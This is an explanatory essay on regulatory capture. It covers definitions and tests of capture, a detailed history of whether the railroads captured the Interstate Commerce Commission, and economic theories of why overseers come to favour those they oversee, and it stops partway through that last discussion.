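# When control systems are captured by those they were built to restrain: historical cases and their bearing on AI

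## What counts as the capture of a control system?

A control system is any body, rule or instrument that one party sets up to restrain another. Examples include regulators, auditors, wiretaps, parliamentary oversight committees and palace guards. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists, lawyers and political scientists have paid particular attention to one way such systems fail, in which the system ends up working for the party it should restrain. They call this capture. Most of their research concerns government agencies that regulate industries, mainly in the United States, and capture of such agencies is usually called regulatory capture. Researchers have since applied the idea to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Wei et al. (2024), for example, interviewed 17 experts about corporate influence on US policy for general-purpose AI systems.

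### Three roles

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an economist's study of how organisations supervise their members, describes a chain of three parties. In one example, a restaurant owner who cannot be in the dining room every evening hires a maître d' to supervise the waiters. The owner is the designer, who sets up the control system and should benefit from it. The maître d' is the overseer, who does the controlling on the designer's behalf, and the waiters are the restrained party.

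The owner employs a maître d' to see things the owner does not, but this leaves the owner exposed, because a maître d' who knows which waiters are careless can keep quiet about it. Tirole finds the same structure among investors, auditors and firms, among generals, colonels and regiments, and among voters, their government and the companies it regulates. Political scientists have come to a similar view of regulation. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, argue that scholars usually picture only a rule-maker and a rule-taker, and so miss the go-betweens who do much of the monitoring.

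### Three patterns

A restaurant owner can lose control in several ways. For example, the maître d' may start reporting that late waiters came on time, in return for a share of their tips. The maître d', whose job is to oversee the waiters, then serves their interests instead of the owner's.

Or suppose the owner puts a camera over the till, and a waiter or a burglar learns the password and uses the camera to find out when the owner is away. The camera works as before, but someone else is now using it. This is a turned instrument, meaning a tool of surveillance or force that another party takes over and uses against those who ordered it.

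Lastly, an overseer may take power for itself, as when a maître d' who has the keys, the reservation book and the staff's loyalty pushes the owner out and runs the restaurant. Rulers face this danger because a force strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to remove them, a problem called the guardianship dilemma.

Strictly speaking, a control system is captured only when the overseer comes to serve the party it was meant to restrain. Someone who steals a password has not won over an overseer, and when an overseer seizes power, the restrained party may gain nothing. These cases still belong together because in each one the designer entrusts information or force to an overseer it cannot fully monitor, and someone other than the designer ends up using it. Research on go-betweens has widened in a similar way. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) distinguishes cases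 in which the regulated capture the go-between from cases in which the go-between captures the regulator. The second kind comes close to an overseer's seizure of power.

Some of these patterns are much easier to recognise than others. A palace coup is hard to miss. A stolen wiretap can stay secret for years, but once it is discovered there is little argument about what happened. An overseer who has drifted to the other side may look to the designer, and even to himself, like someone doing his job sensibly. Bagley (2010) observed in *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that capture "can look a lot like cooperation". This is why efforts to define capture have concentrated on capture proper.

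### A definition and its terms

Carpenter and Moss give the most careful definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say it occurs when rules or their application are "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

A single bad decision is not capture, because the definition requires that regulation be redirected repeatedly. The definition covers statutes as well as their enforcement, so an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. "Industry" is shorthand, since a trade union could twist regulation in the same way. Extending the definition to control systems in general, a system is captured when the party it restrains repeatedly and deliberately turns it away from its designer's purpose and towards that party's own interest.

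Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent and action by the industry narrows their definition of capture the most. An industry may benefit from regulation by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or because a sound rule happened to suit it, and they count none of these cases as capture.

Earlier theorists had in mind established firms that use regulation to shut out competitors. Chief among these theorists was the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss also count cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. They believe that most of the alarm in recent decades has concerned this form.

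### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when it reduces the benefit of control without cancelling it, and strong when the public would be better off with no control or with a wholly new one. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, put this in a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η (the Greek letter eta) the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if it reverses that verdict:

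B − K − C < η

In an invented example with η at zero, an inspectorate prevents 100 units of harm at a cost of 40. If capture removes 30 units of that benefit, the public is still 30 better off than with no inspectorate, so the capture is weak. If it removes 70, the public is 10 worse off, and the capture is strong. An inspectorate that prevents only 45 units of harm at the same cost is strongly captured once it loses just over 5. Whether capture is weak or strong therefore depends on how much net benefit the control still provides. How thoroughly the industry dominates the overseer is a separate question, although Moss and Carpenter expect strong capture and industry dominance to go together in practice. Carpenter has not always separated the two. In a later essay, republished by ProMarket, he describes strong capture as policy that industry in effect writes and carries out.

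The distinction between strong and weak capture matters because they call for different remedies. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, points out that a diagnosis of strong capture can justify closing whole agencies or stopping Congress from giving them broad powers, whereas weak capture calls for better-designed agencies and adjustments to judicial review. Where strong capture is corrosive, abolishing the agency would give the industry what it wanted, so it may be more sensible to replace the overseer, as France did with its medicines regulator after a drug scandal. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is "quite rare". Their evidence comes mostly from American regulatory agencies, which are subject to courts, press scrutiny and public comment procedures, so we can infer little from it about palace guards or secret services.

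### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

1. Offer an account of the public interest that others can contest and that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest, so described, and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

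The first requirement is hard to apply because, as Engstrom notes, people can defend almost any policy as being in the public interest. Carpenter's later essay suggests using the statutes that the legislature has passed as the measure and looking for departures from them that favour industry. This method also suits other control systems, whose designers often left a charter, an order or a warrant stating what they wanted. However, it can miss capture when the industry shaped the statute itself.

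Showing a shift in policy also requires some idea of what the policy would have been without the industry's pressure. Kaur and May (2025), in *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concede that this is usually unobservable.

Most claims of capture skip the third requirement and offer a motive instead. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling days before the father's death, the police have reason to investigate the son, but the quarrel is not enough to convict him. A famous letter of 1892 has the same weakness. In it, a railroad lawyer predicted that the federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view, but his prediction is not evidence that it did. Looking for who gained does not help either, because every regulation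 moves money from some people to others.

A fuller search of the historical record can undermine an accepted account of capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to existing stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the episode for the 2014 volume and found that others had opposed expansion for their own reasons. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the spectrum. The broadcasters were divided, and some of them were among the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

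### Failures that resemble capture

Bribery is one means of capture, but either can occur without the other. An inspector who takes cash to pass one dirty kitchen is corrupt, but the inspectorate's policy has not changed. A company can also win officials over without paying them while they are in office. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) use a mathematical model to show that a firm may prefer promising a lucrative future job to making a hidden payment. Because jobs are visible, they show that the firm is committed to rewarding lenient regulators.

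A control system can fail through incompetence alone, without any help from the party it restrains. Bagley warned the senators that capture can be made to explain any foolish decision. He said one has to ask whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without the industry's pressure, and most of the time nobody can know.

Underfunding is harder to separate from capture. Bagley's example was the US consumer product safety regulator, which was so short of staff that it was no match for the companies it regulated. By itself, such a shortage is the designer's failure. But Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, lists defunding agencies as one pathway to capture. If companies lobbied for the cuts to escape inspection, the case might well pass the Carpenter-Moss test.

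Other controls are weak by design. Shapiro remarks that an agency which hands out favours written into its statute is only carrying out a "defective mandate". The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, had orders both to promote drilling and to keep it safe. Some of its staff took bribes and excessive gifts from the industry. Christopher Carrigan nonetheless argues, in the 2014 volume, that the agency put production first because voters and elected politicians wanted it to. Shapiro considers the agency a clear case of capture. They disagree about how much the industry's pressure added to instructions that already favoured drilling, and evidence of improper gifts is not enough to settle the question.

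An election can also make an agency look captured. In the 1980s, many observers thought the US Environmental Protection Agency was putting industry first, and Bagley quotes two commentators who held that the Reagan administration had "donated" the agency to industry. But voters had elected a president whose hostility to regulation was well known.

### Is the test too strict?

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the 2014 volume, Wallach calls the volume's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", chiefly because the public interest is hard to identify. He doubts that any case could meet it without controversy, and he thinks the editors admit this. In a footnote, the editors name the case that seems to come closest, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled entry to the US airline business. Critics had argued openly in Congress that the board protected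 a cartel, but according to the editors, proof that the airlines' intent and action moved its policy "remains elusive".

Wallach also complains that several chapters of the book quietly relax the test. In one, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee infers capture from an industry's disproportionate involvement in rule-making and its consistent influence on the results, without any account of the public interest. Wallach suspects that people keep using the word because it helps them win arguments. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain why its policy is bad, since anyone who defends the policy can look like a tool of special interests. The judge Richard Posner, another contributor, suggests retiring the term.

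Carpenter and Moss grant that their standard may miss real cases, but answer that over-diagnosis is at present "far more common". Some later evidence from one of the contributors Wallach criticised supports them. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) surveyed interest groups that had taken part in developing 41 US Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents, and gave them all the same definition of capture. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. This does not show that they were wrong, because groups hurt by real capture would also be among the losers. But participants in the same rule-making disagreed, so some of them must have been wrong.

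Capture may be more common than the few proven cases suggest. Engstrom finds hardly any solid evidence for the classic form of capture, but he adds that scholars may have been looking in the wrong place. American agencies write general rules in public, under procedures that let opponents object. They decide individual disputes with less publicity, and courts rarely review a decision not to pursue a violator. He thinks capture is more likely in these smaller decisions, which are also the least documented.

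Shapiro would therefore require less proof. He would presume capture if an agency consistently adopts the policies that the regulated companies favour, and leave the agency or the companies to justify the choices. This suits a legislature that has to act before proof is available, but it would also treat some honest overseers as captured. Nolan McCarty shows in the 2014 volume that on complex subjects a regulator who needs the industry's information can make decisions that favour the industry while sincerely pursuing the public interest.

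The stricter test is still better for judging historical cases, provided that scholars keep examining cases that fail one part of it. Carpenter and Moss ask only that scholars who lack one of the three elements be careful about what they have established. Very often they will have established a clear departure from the designer's purpose, but the restrained party's share in causing it will still be open to dispute.

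## Did the railroads capture the Interstate Commerce Commission?

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads, later gave it authority over pipelines, trucks and barges, and abolished it in 1995. The ICC is the most cited example of a captured agency, largely because of two scholars. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the Commission had come to depend on the railroads after the First World War. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start. The evidence for capture is much stronger for some periods than for others, so each period should be judged separately.

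### Who wanted the 1887 Act?

In the 1870s and 1880s American farmers complained that railroads overcharged them and gave favoured customers better terms. Several states passed laws against these abuses, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate interstate traffic. Congress passed the Act to Regulate Commerce the following year. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, names farmers and equally dissatisfied commercial shippers (businesses that sent goods by rail) as the political force behind the Act. The Act outlawed pooling, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue so that none had a reason to cut its rates.

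Kolko's book *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* reversed this account. Harbeson (1967) sets out its thesis in a critical article with the same main title. According to Kolko, the railroads had failed to keep rates and profits stable by agreement among themselves and welcomed a government that would do it for them. They also preferred federal regulation to state laws, which they thought punitive and harder to influence. Kolko conceded that the railroads had not, strictly speaking, begun the movement for regulation and that no law could have passed without shippers' support. But he held that the shippers were divided, so the railroads could always find some group of them to back their preferred legislation.

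Some of the evidence for this thesis also counts against it. *The Progressive Era*, by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who admired Kolko's work, traces the Act to an 1876 bill. Independent oil producers in Pennsylvania had asked for that bill, which would have banned the rebates railroads gave some customers. Rothbard also quotes a statement from the period that railroad managers generally wanted a government-approved confederation to divide competitive traffic among them. Such an arrangement was a pool, which the 1887 Act banned.

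Later critics have questioned both Kolko's reasoning and his use of sources. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013), Bradley and Roger Donway object that Kolko took executives' failure to protest against regulation as a sign that they did not believe in free markets. Railroads held state charters that imposed public duties on them, so their executives could hardly claim that the lines were private property like a farm or a shop. In a follow-up note, Bradley and Donway cite a quotation they think Kolko distorted. He presented the railroad magnate James J. Hill as praising trusts for preventing ruinous competition, when Hill was explaining why people's hostility to them was understandable. Their longer critique, published on the economics website Econlib in 2015, warns all historians to be "extremely wary of quoting Kolko", though it credits him with some valuable work.

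The 1887 Act therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture, which requires that the industry helped turn policy away from the public interest. Some railroads did want federal regulation, but the law gave shippers much of what they had asked for and denied the railroads their main request.

### The Olney letter and the defeats in court

The railroads fought the Commission in court and usually won. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a witness's refusal to answer questions that might incriminate him, which made it harder for the Commission to gather evidence about illegal rates. In 1897 the Court held that the Commission had no power to set future rates. Another decision that year weakened the rule against charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line.

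In December 1892, Richard Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote a famous letter to Charles E. Perkins, a railroad president. Perkins was considering an attempt to have the 1887 Act repealed, and Olney advised against it. He wrote that the courts had already limited the Commission so much that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, yet it satisfied the public's demand that somebody supervise the railroads. He expected such a body to lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, and concluded that the railroads would be wiser to make use of the Commission than to get rid of it.

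Olney's letter is only a prediction, as Carpenter and Moss point out, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that the railroads captured the ICC. For the next 25 years the Commission mostly did the opposite of what Olney expected. The letter also fits poorly with Kolko's argument, because Olney wrote it to persuade a railroad president not to seek the Act's repeal. Huntington relied on it less than its fame suggests, quoting it in a footnote as an early statement of a policy that he thought the railroads adopted only much later.

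The court defeats are harder to classify. The railroads sued deliberately, and the rulings shifted policy in their favor, so the case meets part of the test. But judges made these decisions by interpreting the statute, and the Commission was on the losing side. When a court reads a law more narrowly than the legislature wants, the legislature can rewrite the law, as Congress did in 1906.

Meanwhile, Congress passed the Elkins Act of 1903, which tightened the ban on rebates. The railroads had good reason to support it because rebates cost them money. Harbeson accepts that their earnings rose as the concessions disappeared, and that published prices are easier to maintain when nobody can undercut them in secret. But he points out that nobody has shown that the Act raised published rates significantly or made earnings unreasonable. The Act also protected small shippers from rivals who got secret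 discounts, so although it helped the railroads, it did not clearly go against the public interest. From 1887 to 1906 the Commission was weak, but the railroads had not captured it.

### The Commission against the railroads, 1906–1920

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Commission the power to set maximum rates for the future. The Act also enlarged the Commission and barred railroads from owning most of the products they carried. Farmers and shippers had pressed for the law, and President Theodore Roosevelt vigorously supported it.

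The railroads made their first general requests for higher rates after Congress strengthened the Commission again in 1910. In 1911 the Commission rejected these requests and set strict criteria for any future increase. Over the next few years it refused further requests or granted only a small part of them, even after wholesale prices began to climb steeply in 1916. The railroads got substantial relief only in 1918, by which time the federal government was running them. These cases, which Harbeson's reply to Kolko also discusses, are hard to reconcile with the idea that the railroads had designed federal regulation to secure their profits.

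Writers sympathetic to the railroads have criticised the Commission for holding rates too low in these years. Huntington attributes its refusals to raise rates to its dependence on farmers and shippers for political support. If either account is right, pre-war rates are a poor baseline for judging whether later increases were too generous, since some of the rise after 1918 may have corrected earlier decisions that favoured shippers. But neither account suggests that the Commission was working for the railroads, and the charge of capture is clearly wrong for 1906 to 1920.

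### A new mandate in 1920

Wartime traffic overwhelmed the railroads, and service at the port of New York broke down so badly that President Wilson put the railroads under federal control. The Transportation Act of 1920, which set the terms for private operation after the war, greatly changed the Commission's duties. The Commission now had to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a "fair return" on the value of its property. It could also approve pools, set minimum rates, and take excess profits from strong railroads to help weak ones.

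Huntington dates the Commission's turn towards the railroads to this period. In his theory, an agency survives only while it has more political support than opposition, because it needs allies to protect its budget and powers. Before the war the Commission could rely on farmers, shippers and progressive presidents. But it had since stopped the worst abuses, so shippers took less interest in it, and farmers were losing influence as the cities grew. Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. The railroads had decided to accept the Commission, and it needed their cooperation to carry out its larger programme. Huntington argues that the Commission turned to them for support and gave them favourable decisions in return.

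Huntington graphed freight rates and wholesale prices, both indexed to 100 in 1913, and labelled the gap between them "the price of railroad support". From 1924 to 1929 freight rates stood at about 165 and wholesale prices at about 140. Between 1929 and 1932 wholesale prices fell by more than 30 per cent, while the Commission granted emergency increases that pushed freight rates up slightly. In 1945 freight rates were at 173.8 and wholesale prices at 151.6.

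In *The ICC Re-Examined*, a 1953 exchange in the *Yale Law Journal*, Huntington defended these claims against Charles Morgan, the Commission's chief carrier research analyst, who wrote in a personal capacity. Morgan argued that the Commission had to consider what it cost to run a railroad, not wholesale prices, and that the railroads had on average earned less than a fair return. He also pointed out that the freight index moved when the mix of goods changed, even if rates stayed the same. Huntington called this last criticism "quite valid" but thought the index was still good enough to show the change in policy after 1920.

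The index has another weakness as evidence of capture. Huntington notes that regulated prices normally lag behind violent swings in other prices. When prices collapse, as they did after 1929, this lag would produce a gap like the one on his graph even under an impartial regulator. The lag does not explain the emergency increases, but the 1920 Act provides an explanation, because in it Congress told the Commission to look after the industry's earnings. The Commission also did not always side with the railroads. It cut rates by 10 per cent in 1922 and refused an increase in the western states in 1926. It also ordered lower rates for Californian growers, though the Supreme Court later overturned the order.

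Revell (2000), in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy*, disputes the related claim that conservative appointees made the Commission friendly to the railroads during the 1920s. In 1922, when progressive influence was supposedly still strong, the Commission declined to make the Pennsylvania Railroad share more of its terminal tracks in York. One of Wilson's appointees dissented because he thought even this decision was too hard on the company. In 1928, the supposedly conservative Commission made another railroad continue sharing twelve miles of its main line with a competitor. Joseph Eastman, a commissioner known for favouring government ownership of railroads, voted against this. Revell concludes that precedent and procedure gave the commissioners considerable independence from outside pressure. However, disputes between two railroads over tracks provide little evidence about rate decisions,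 where the whole industry was on the same side.

Revell also draws on the legal scholar I. L. Sharfman's 1930s history of the Commission for evidence of who pressured it. Sharfman found that presidents and members of Congress had tried to influence decisions, usually on behalf of a region. Harding once contacted a commissioner directly. Sharfman declared that private interests had never tried to influence decisions. That is hard to believe if it covers every form of lobbying, but it does mean an informed observer had seen no sign of the railroads dictating decisions.

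One could still argue that the railroads captured Congress in 1920 and had the mandate rewritten, but Huntington does not try to prove this. The historians Ari and Olive Hoogenboom, whom Revell cites, think one of the commissioners was probably the main author of the House version of the Act. Capture between 1920 and 1935 is therefore unproven. The Commission's policy moved towards the railroads' interests in those years, but nobody has shown that it departed from its new mandate or that the industry caused the change.

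### Trucks and barges, 1935–1950

By the early 1930s trucks were taking traffic from the railroads, and the railroads wanted the Commission to regulate them. The Commission acknowledged in 1932 that almost nobody was asking for protection against high trucking charges. It wrote that the demand came "chiefly from the railroads", which wanted minimum rates to stop truckers from undercutting them. The Commission endorsed regulation of trucks that year.

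Representatives of the railroad executives then helped draft the legislation. The main farm organisations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed it. The truckers' association dropped its opposition after being assured that a separate bureau of the Commission would handle trucking. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935 and, in 1940, extended the Commission's control to barges and coastal shipping over the objections of farm organisations and most of the water carriers. The Commission set up the trucking bureau but gradually took away several of its functions.

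Huntington documents the railroads' support for the Commission in this period. Their trade association praised its expertise and impartiality, and a railroad lawyer wrote a book to show how well it had done its job. They also defended it in Congress. When President Truman proposed in 1950 to give several commissions stronger chairmen chosen by the president, railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings. The Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13 but let similar plans for the trade and power commissions stand. Huntington concludes that railroad support saved the ICC, although his footnote shows that the Senate also narrowly rejected the plan for the communications commission, in which the railroads had no obvious stake.

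Praise from a regulated industry is weak evidence of capture, since companies may be content with a regulator that is competent and fair. Morgan countered with a list of railroad complaints, including that the Commission granted operating rights to truckers too freely. He added that the railroads had defended the Commission's independence to protect themselves. This is compatible with Huntington's argument, because a company that benefits from its regulator's decisions has good reason to defend that regulator.

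The Commission's decisions are better evidence, especially where it treated competitors differently under the same rule. The law required railroads to justify rate increases but not reductions. Congress applied identical wording to truckers in 1938, yet until 1940 the Commission still made truckers, but not railroads, justify reductions. It usually made truckers charge enough to cover a share of their fixed costs, but let railroads quote competitive rates that covered only the extra cost of carrying the goods. In 1940 railroads in the South filed lower ratings on some 3,500 commodities, in a class of traffic on which their rates were known not to cover costs. The Commission let the changes take effect without suspending them for investigation, despite vigorous protests from truckers.

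Barge operators had similar grievances. The Commission let railroads charge more to carry grain east from Chicago if it had arrived there by barge, until the Supreme Court struck down the practice in 1947. It also readily exempted railroads from the rule on short and long journeys. With an exemption, a railroad could cut its rates to a port, where it competed with ships, and keep them high at inland towns that had no alternative. The US Maritime Commission, which oversaw shipping, found in 1939 that the ICC had wholly or partly granted requests for exemptions in 25 of 28 recent cases. The barge lines' main complaint about rates for journeys made partly by barge and partly by rail took thirteen years to decide.

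Huntington also found that the Commission had tolerated price-fixing. In 1932 the major western railroads signed an agreement with elaborate procedures for settling disputes over rates. Members of the Commission knew of it for eleven years but never made the railroads file it, although the law required them to. The Justice Department learned of the agreement in 1943 and asked for a copy. The railroads provided one five days later, filed the agreement with the Commission the same day, and cancelled it nine days after that. The Commission then lobbied for a law exempting such arrangements from antitrust prosecution, and Congress passed it in 1948 over Truman's veto.

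Morgan had an answer to most of these examples. He said the Commission made truckers justify low rates to protect them from ruinous competition with one another, and the truckers themselves had first asked for some of the minimum rates. The eventual barge decision favoured the barge lines, and only the railroads appealed. Shippers almost unanimously supported the 1948 law, and of the 29 agreements the Commission had decided under that law by June 1953, it had approved only 6 exactly as submitted. These replies make individual decisions look more defensible, but they do not fully explain why the Commission applied the same words differently to truckers and railroads, or why it left the western agreement alone.

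Huntington's original article meets the first requirement of the three-part test, an account of the public interest, because it judges the Commission by a policy Congress had set. In 1940 Congress declared that national policy was "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", and Huntington accused the Commission of subverting that intention. Judged by this policy, or by the wording of 1938, several of the decisions on trucks and barges are departures that favoured the railroads. Huntington's argument in the 1953 exchange would not meet this requirement on its own, because he insisted there that he was describing whom the decisions helped, not whether they were economically or socially wise.

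The railroads campaigned openly for the 1935 and 1940 Acts. It is less clear whether they deliberately influenced the Commission's decisions. Huntington shows that the railroads supported the Commission and that it often favoured them, and he infers a bargain between them. But a body that had spent half a century regulating railroads, with instructions to keep them solvent, might have favoured them without a bargain. Huntington himself wrote that there had never been anything resembling improper influence or scandal in the Commission's specific cases.

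The railroads therefore probably captured the Commission from 1935 to 1950, but only where they competed with other carriers, and their part in individual decisions is still an inference. Limits on railroad rates still protected customers who had no other way to ship their goods, so any capture there was weak. Trucking regulation may have been strong capture, because most of the customers it might have protected did not want it. Its defenders would reply that unlimited competition in the Depression was bankrupting carriers and making service unreliable, and nobody in this dispute measured the costs and benefits.

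### Decline and abolition

Huntington's best-known statistic is how often the Supreme Court upheld the Commission. The rate fell from about 93 per cent of cases between 1936 and 1940 to 82 per cent over the next five years and 74 per cent between 1946 and 1950. Huntington offered this decline as a sign of "marasmus", a medical term for wasting away, though later readers could easily take it as a measure of capture. He thought the Commission was losing authority because it clung to a declining industry and had alienated everyone else.

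The figures would be poor evidence of capture in any case, because they do not show whether the overturned decisions had favoured the railroads. The Commission also lost repeatedly in the 1890s, when it was fighting the railroads. Morgan reported that its success rate had recovered to 89 and 81 per cent in the two annual reports after Huntington's figures, and warned that wins and losses tend to cluster.

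Huntington wanted Congress to replace the independent ICC with separate commissions for rail, road and water under the Secretary of Commerce. He predicted that a body so dependent on one industry would eventually give way to others, but the Commission survived for another four decades. The railroads did not prosper under it. In 1970 the Penn Central Railroad collapsed in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Congress relaxed the regulation of both railroads and trucking in 1980. By then the old system was defended mainly by the established trucking companies and the truckers' union, which it had protected from new competitors. In 1995 Congress abolished the Commission and passed its remaining duties to the smaller Surface Transportation Board.

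Huntington's evidence ends in the early 1950s, so it cannot establish that the railroads controlled the Commission in its last four decades. Railroad capture in that period remains unproven, and by 1980 it was more plausible that the truckers had captured the Commission.

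## Why do overseers come to serve those they oversee?

The Interstate Commerce Commission often favoured railroads over truckers and barge operators after 1935, but nobody has established why. Huntington inferred that the commission had a bargain with the railroads, but the commissioners could also have acted out of habit, fear of the railroads' allies in Congress, hope of a later job, or reliance on figures the railroads supplied. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed mechanisms of all these kinds, and they call for different remedies. For example, a ban on gifts would not help an inspector who cannot understand the machine he is inspecting.

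### Age and fading attention

The political scientist Marver Bernstein described the best-known sequence. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, argued that regulatory commissions have a life cycle of four stages:

1. **Gestation.** People harmed by some business practice campaign for years until the legislature passes a law.
2. **Youth.** The new commission is keen to fight, but its supporters think they have won and turn to other things. Inexperienced officials then face well-organised companies with little help.
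3. **Maturity.** The commissioners settle into precedent and routine, and begin to act more like managers of the industry than like police.
4. **Old age.** They mostly protect the industry's existing arrangements, until a scandal or an emergency forces a reform.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, the oldest of these agencies, does not fit the sequence well, because it was weak in its first two decades and toughest on the railroads between 1906 and 1920.

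Richard Posner thought the life-cycle theory lacked a mechanism. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974), he asked why only the regulated companies should be able to influence an agency, when their customers have an equally obvious interest in its decisions. He also asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency had been too weak to prevent its creation. And if an agency regulates several competing industries, as the ICC did, the theory doesn't predict which of them the agency will favour.

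In Posner's own account, legislatures delegate work to agencies because they cannot handle more business by adding members. Legislators make decisions by bargaining with one another, which becomes much harder as their number grows. They create an agency when they care strongly about a problem, but other problems soon take up their time and they stop checking on the agency. In a related model by Weingast (1978), based on elections, producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops voting on the issue, but the agency can recover if the issue starts to win votes again. This model fits the ICC better than Bernstein's sequence does, because the Commission became tougher after 1906, when farmers and shippers were pressing Congress for stronger regulation.

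### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

George Stigler explained why the public's attention is so hard to keep. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but most later research on the subject starts from that article. One of his examples was the quotas that limited American oil imports, which he estimated cost $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Shared among some 200 million people, that was about $25 each.

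Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake had good reason to. The companies were also few enough to organise, although each would have preferred to let the others pay for the lobbying. An organised industry can offer a political party votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, each will campaign to replace him, and the people he has protected will hardly notice. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", usually to keep out new competitors. Between 1944 and 1959, for example, the number of licensed interstate motor carriers fell from about 21,000 to under 16,000, while the freight carried by truck grew immensely.

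Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking short-distance freight from the railroads but posed little threat over long distances. If railroads influenced the limits, states where trains carried freight over shorter distances should have had stricter ones, and they did. States with more trucks on farms, or with better roads, allowed heavier trucks. These three factors together accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

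The finding about roads is also consistent with an honest legislature, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. The finding about railroad distances is harder to explain without the railroads' influence. Stigler also examined when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers and dentists, but he admitted that those results were "not robust". This is not much evidence for a general rule about regulation. Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

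Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman corrected the theory five years later. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) showed that a regulator who wants as much political support as possible will normally divide the benefits of regulation among groups, whereas in Stigler's version a single group receives them all.

Suppose a monopolist with no production costs would sell 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar it charges. It earns the most by charging $50. If the regulator cuts the price to $45, the firm loses only $25 in profit, while consumers gain $262.50 from lower prices and extra purchases. A regulator who cares at all about consumers' votes will make that cut. But each further cut costs the firm more. Cutting the price from $10 to $5 would cost the firm $425 and gain consumers $462.50. The regulator stops where another cut would lose as much support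 from the industry as it would gain from consumers. This normally leaves the price somewhere between the competitive and the monopoly level.

Peltzman predicted from his model that when an industry's costs rise or its sales collapse, the regulator will make consumers bear part of the loss, so regulation should favour producers in depressions and consumers in booms. A regulator that balanced both groups, and that the railroads had not captured, would therefore also have granted the emergency rate increases that the Interstate Commerce Commission approved after 1929.

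A few years before he published this model, Peltzman had watched concentrated interests defeat a reform he worked on in government, as he recounts in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). In 1970 and 1971 he was on the staff of President Nixon's economic advisers and sat on a committee that planned to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain from it, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most of its members had truckers and a union branch in their districts and that the lobbying had frightened many of them. The plan failed, but four years later Ford, by then president, revived it, and by about 1980 Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

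Stigler's argument explains the defeat in 1971 better than the later victory. Peltzman thinks the old rules had become too expensive, with inflation rising and the government paying billions to cover the losses of the bankrupt Penn Central. He now holds that industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation and gain influence over how it works only once it exists.

### Why finding winners proves nothing

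Much of the research that followed Stigler looked for whoever gained from a regulation and inferred that they were behind it. Stigler encouraged this, writing in a later note quoted by Carpenter and Moss that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll warned in 1989 of "the lurking danger of tautology" in such reasoning. Any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed" whether the regulator is captured or honest.

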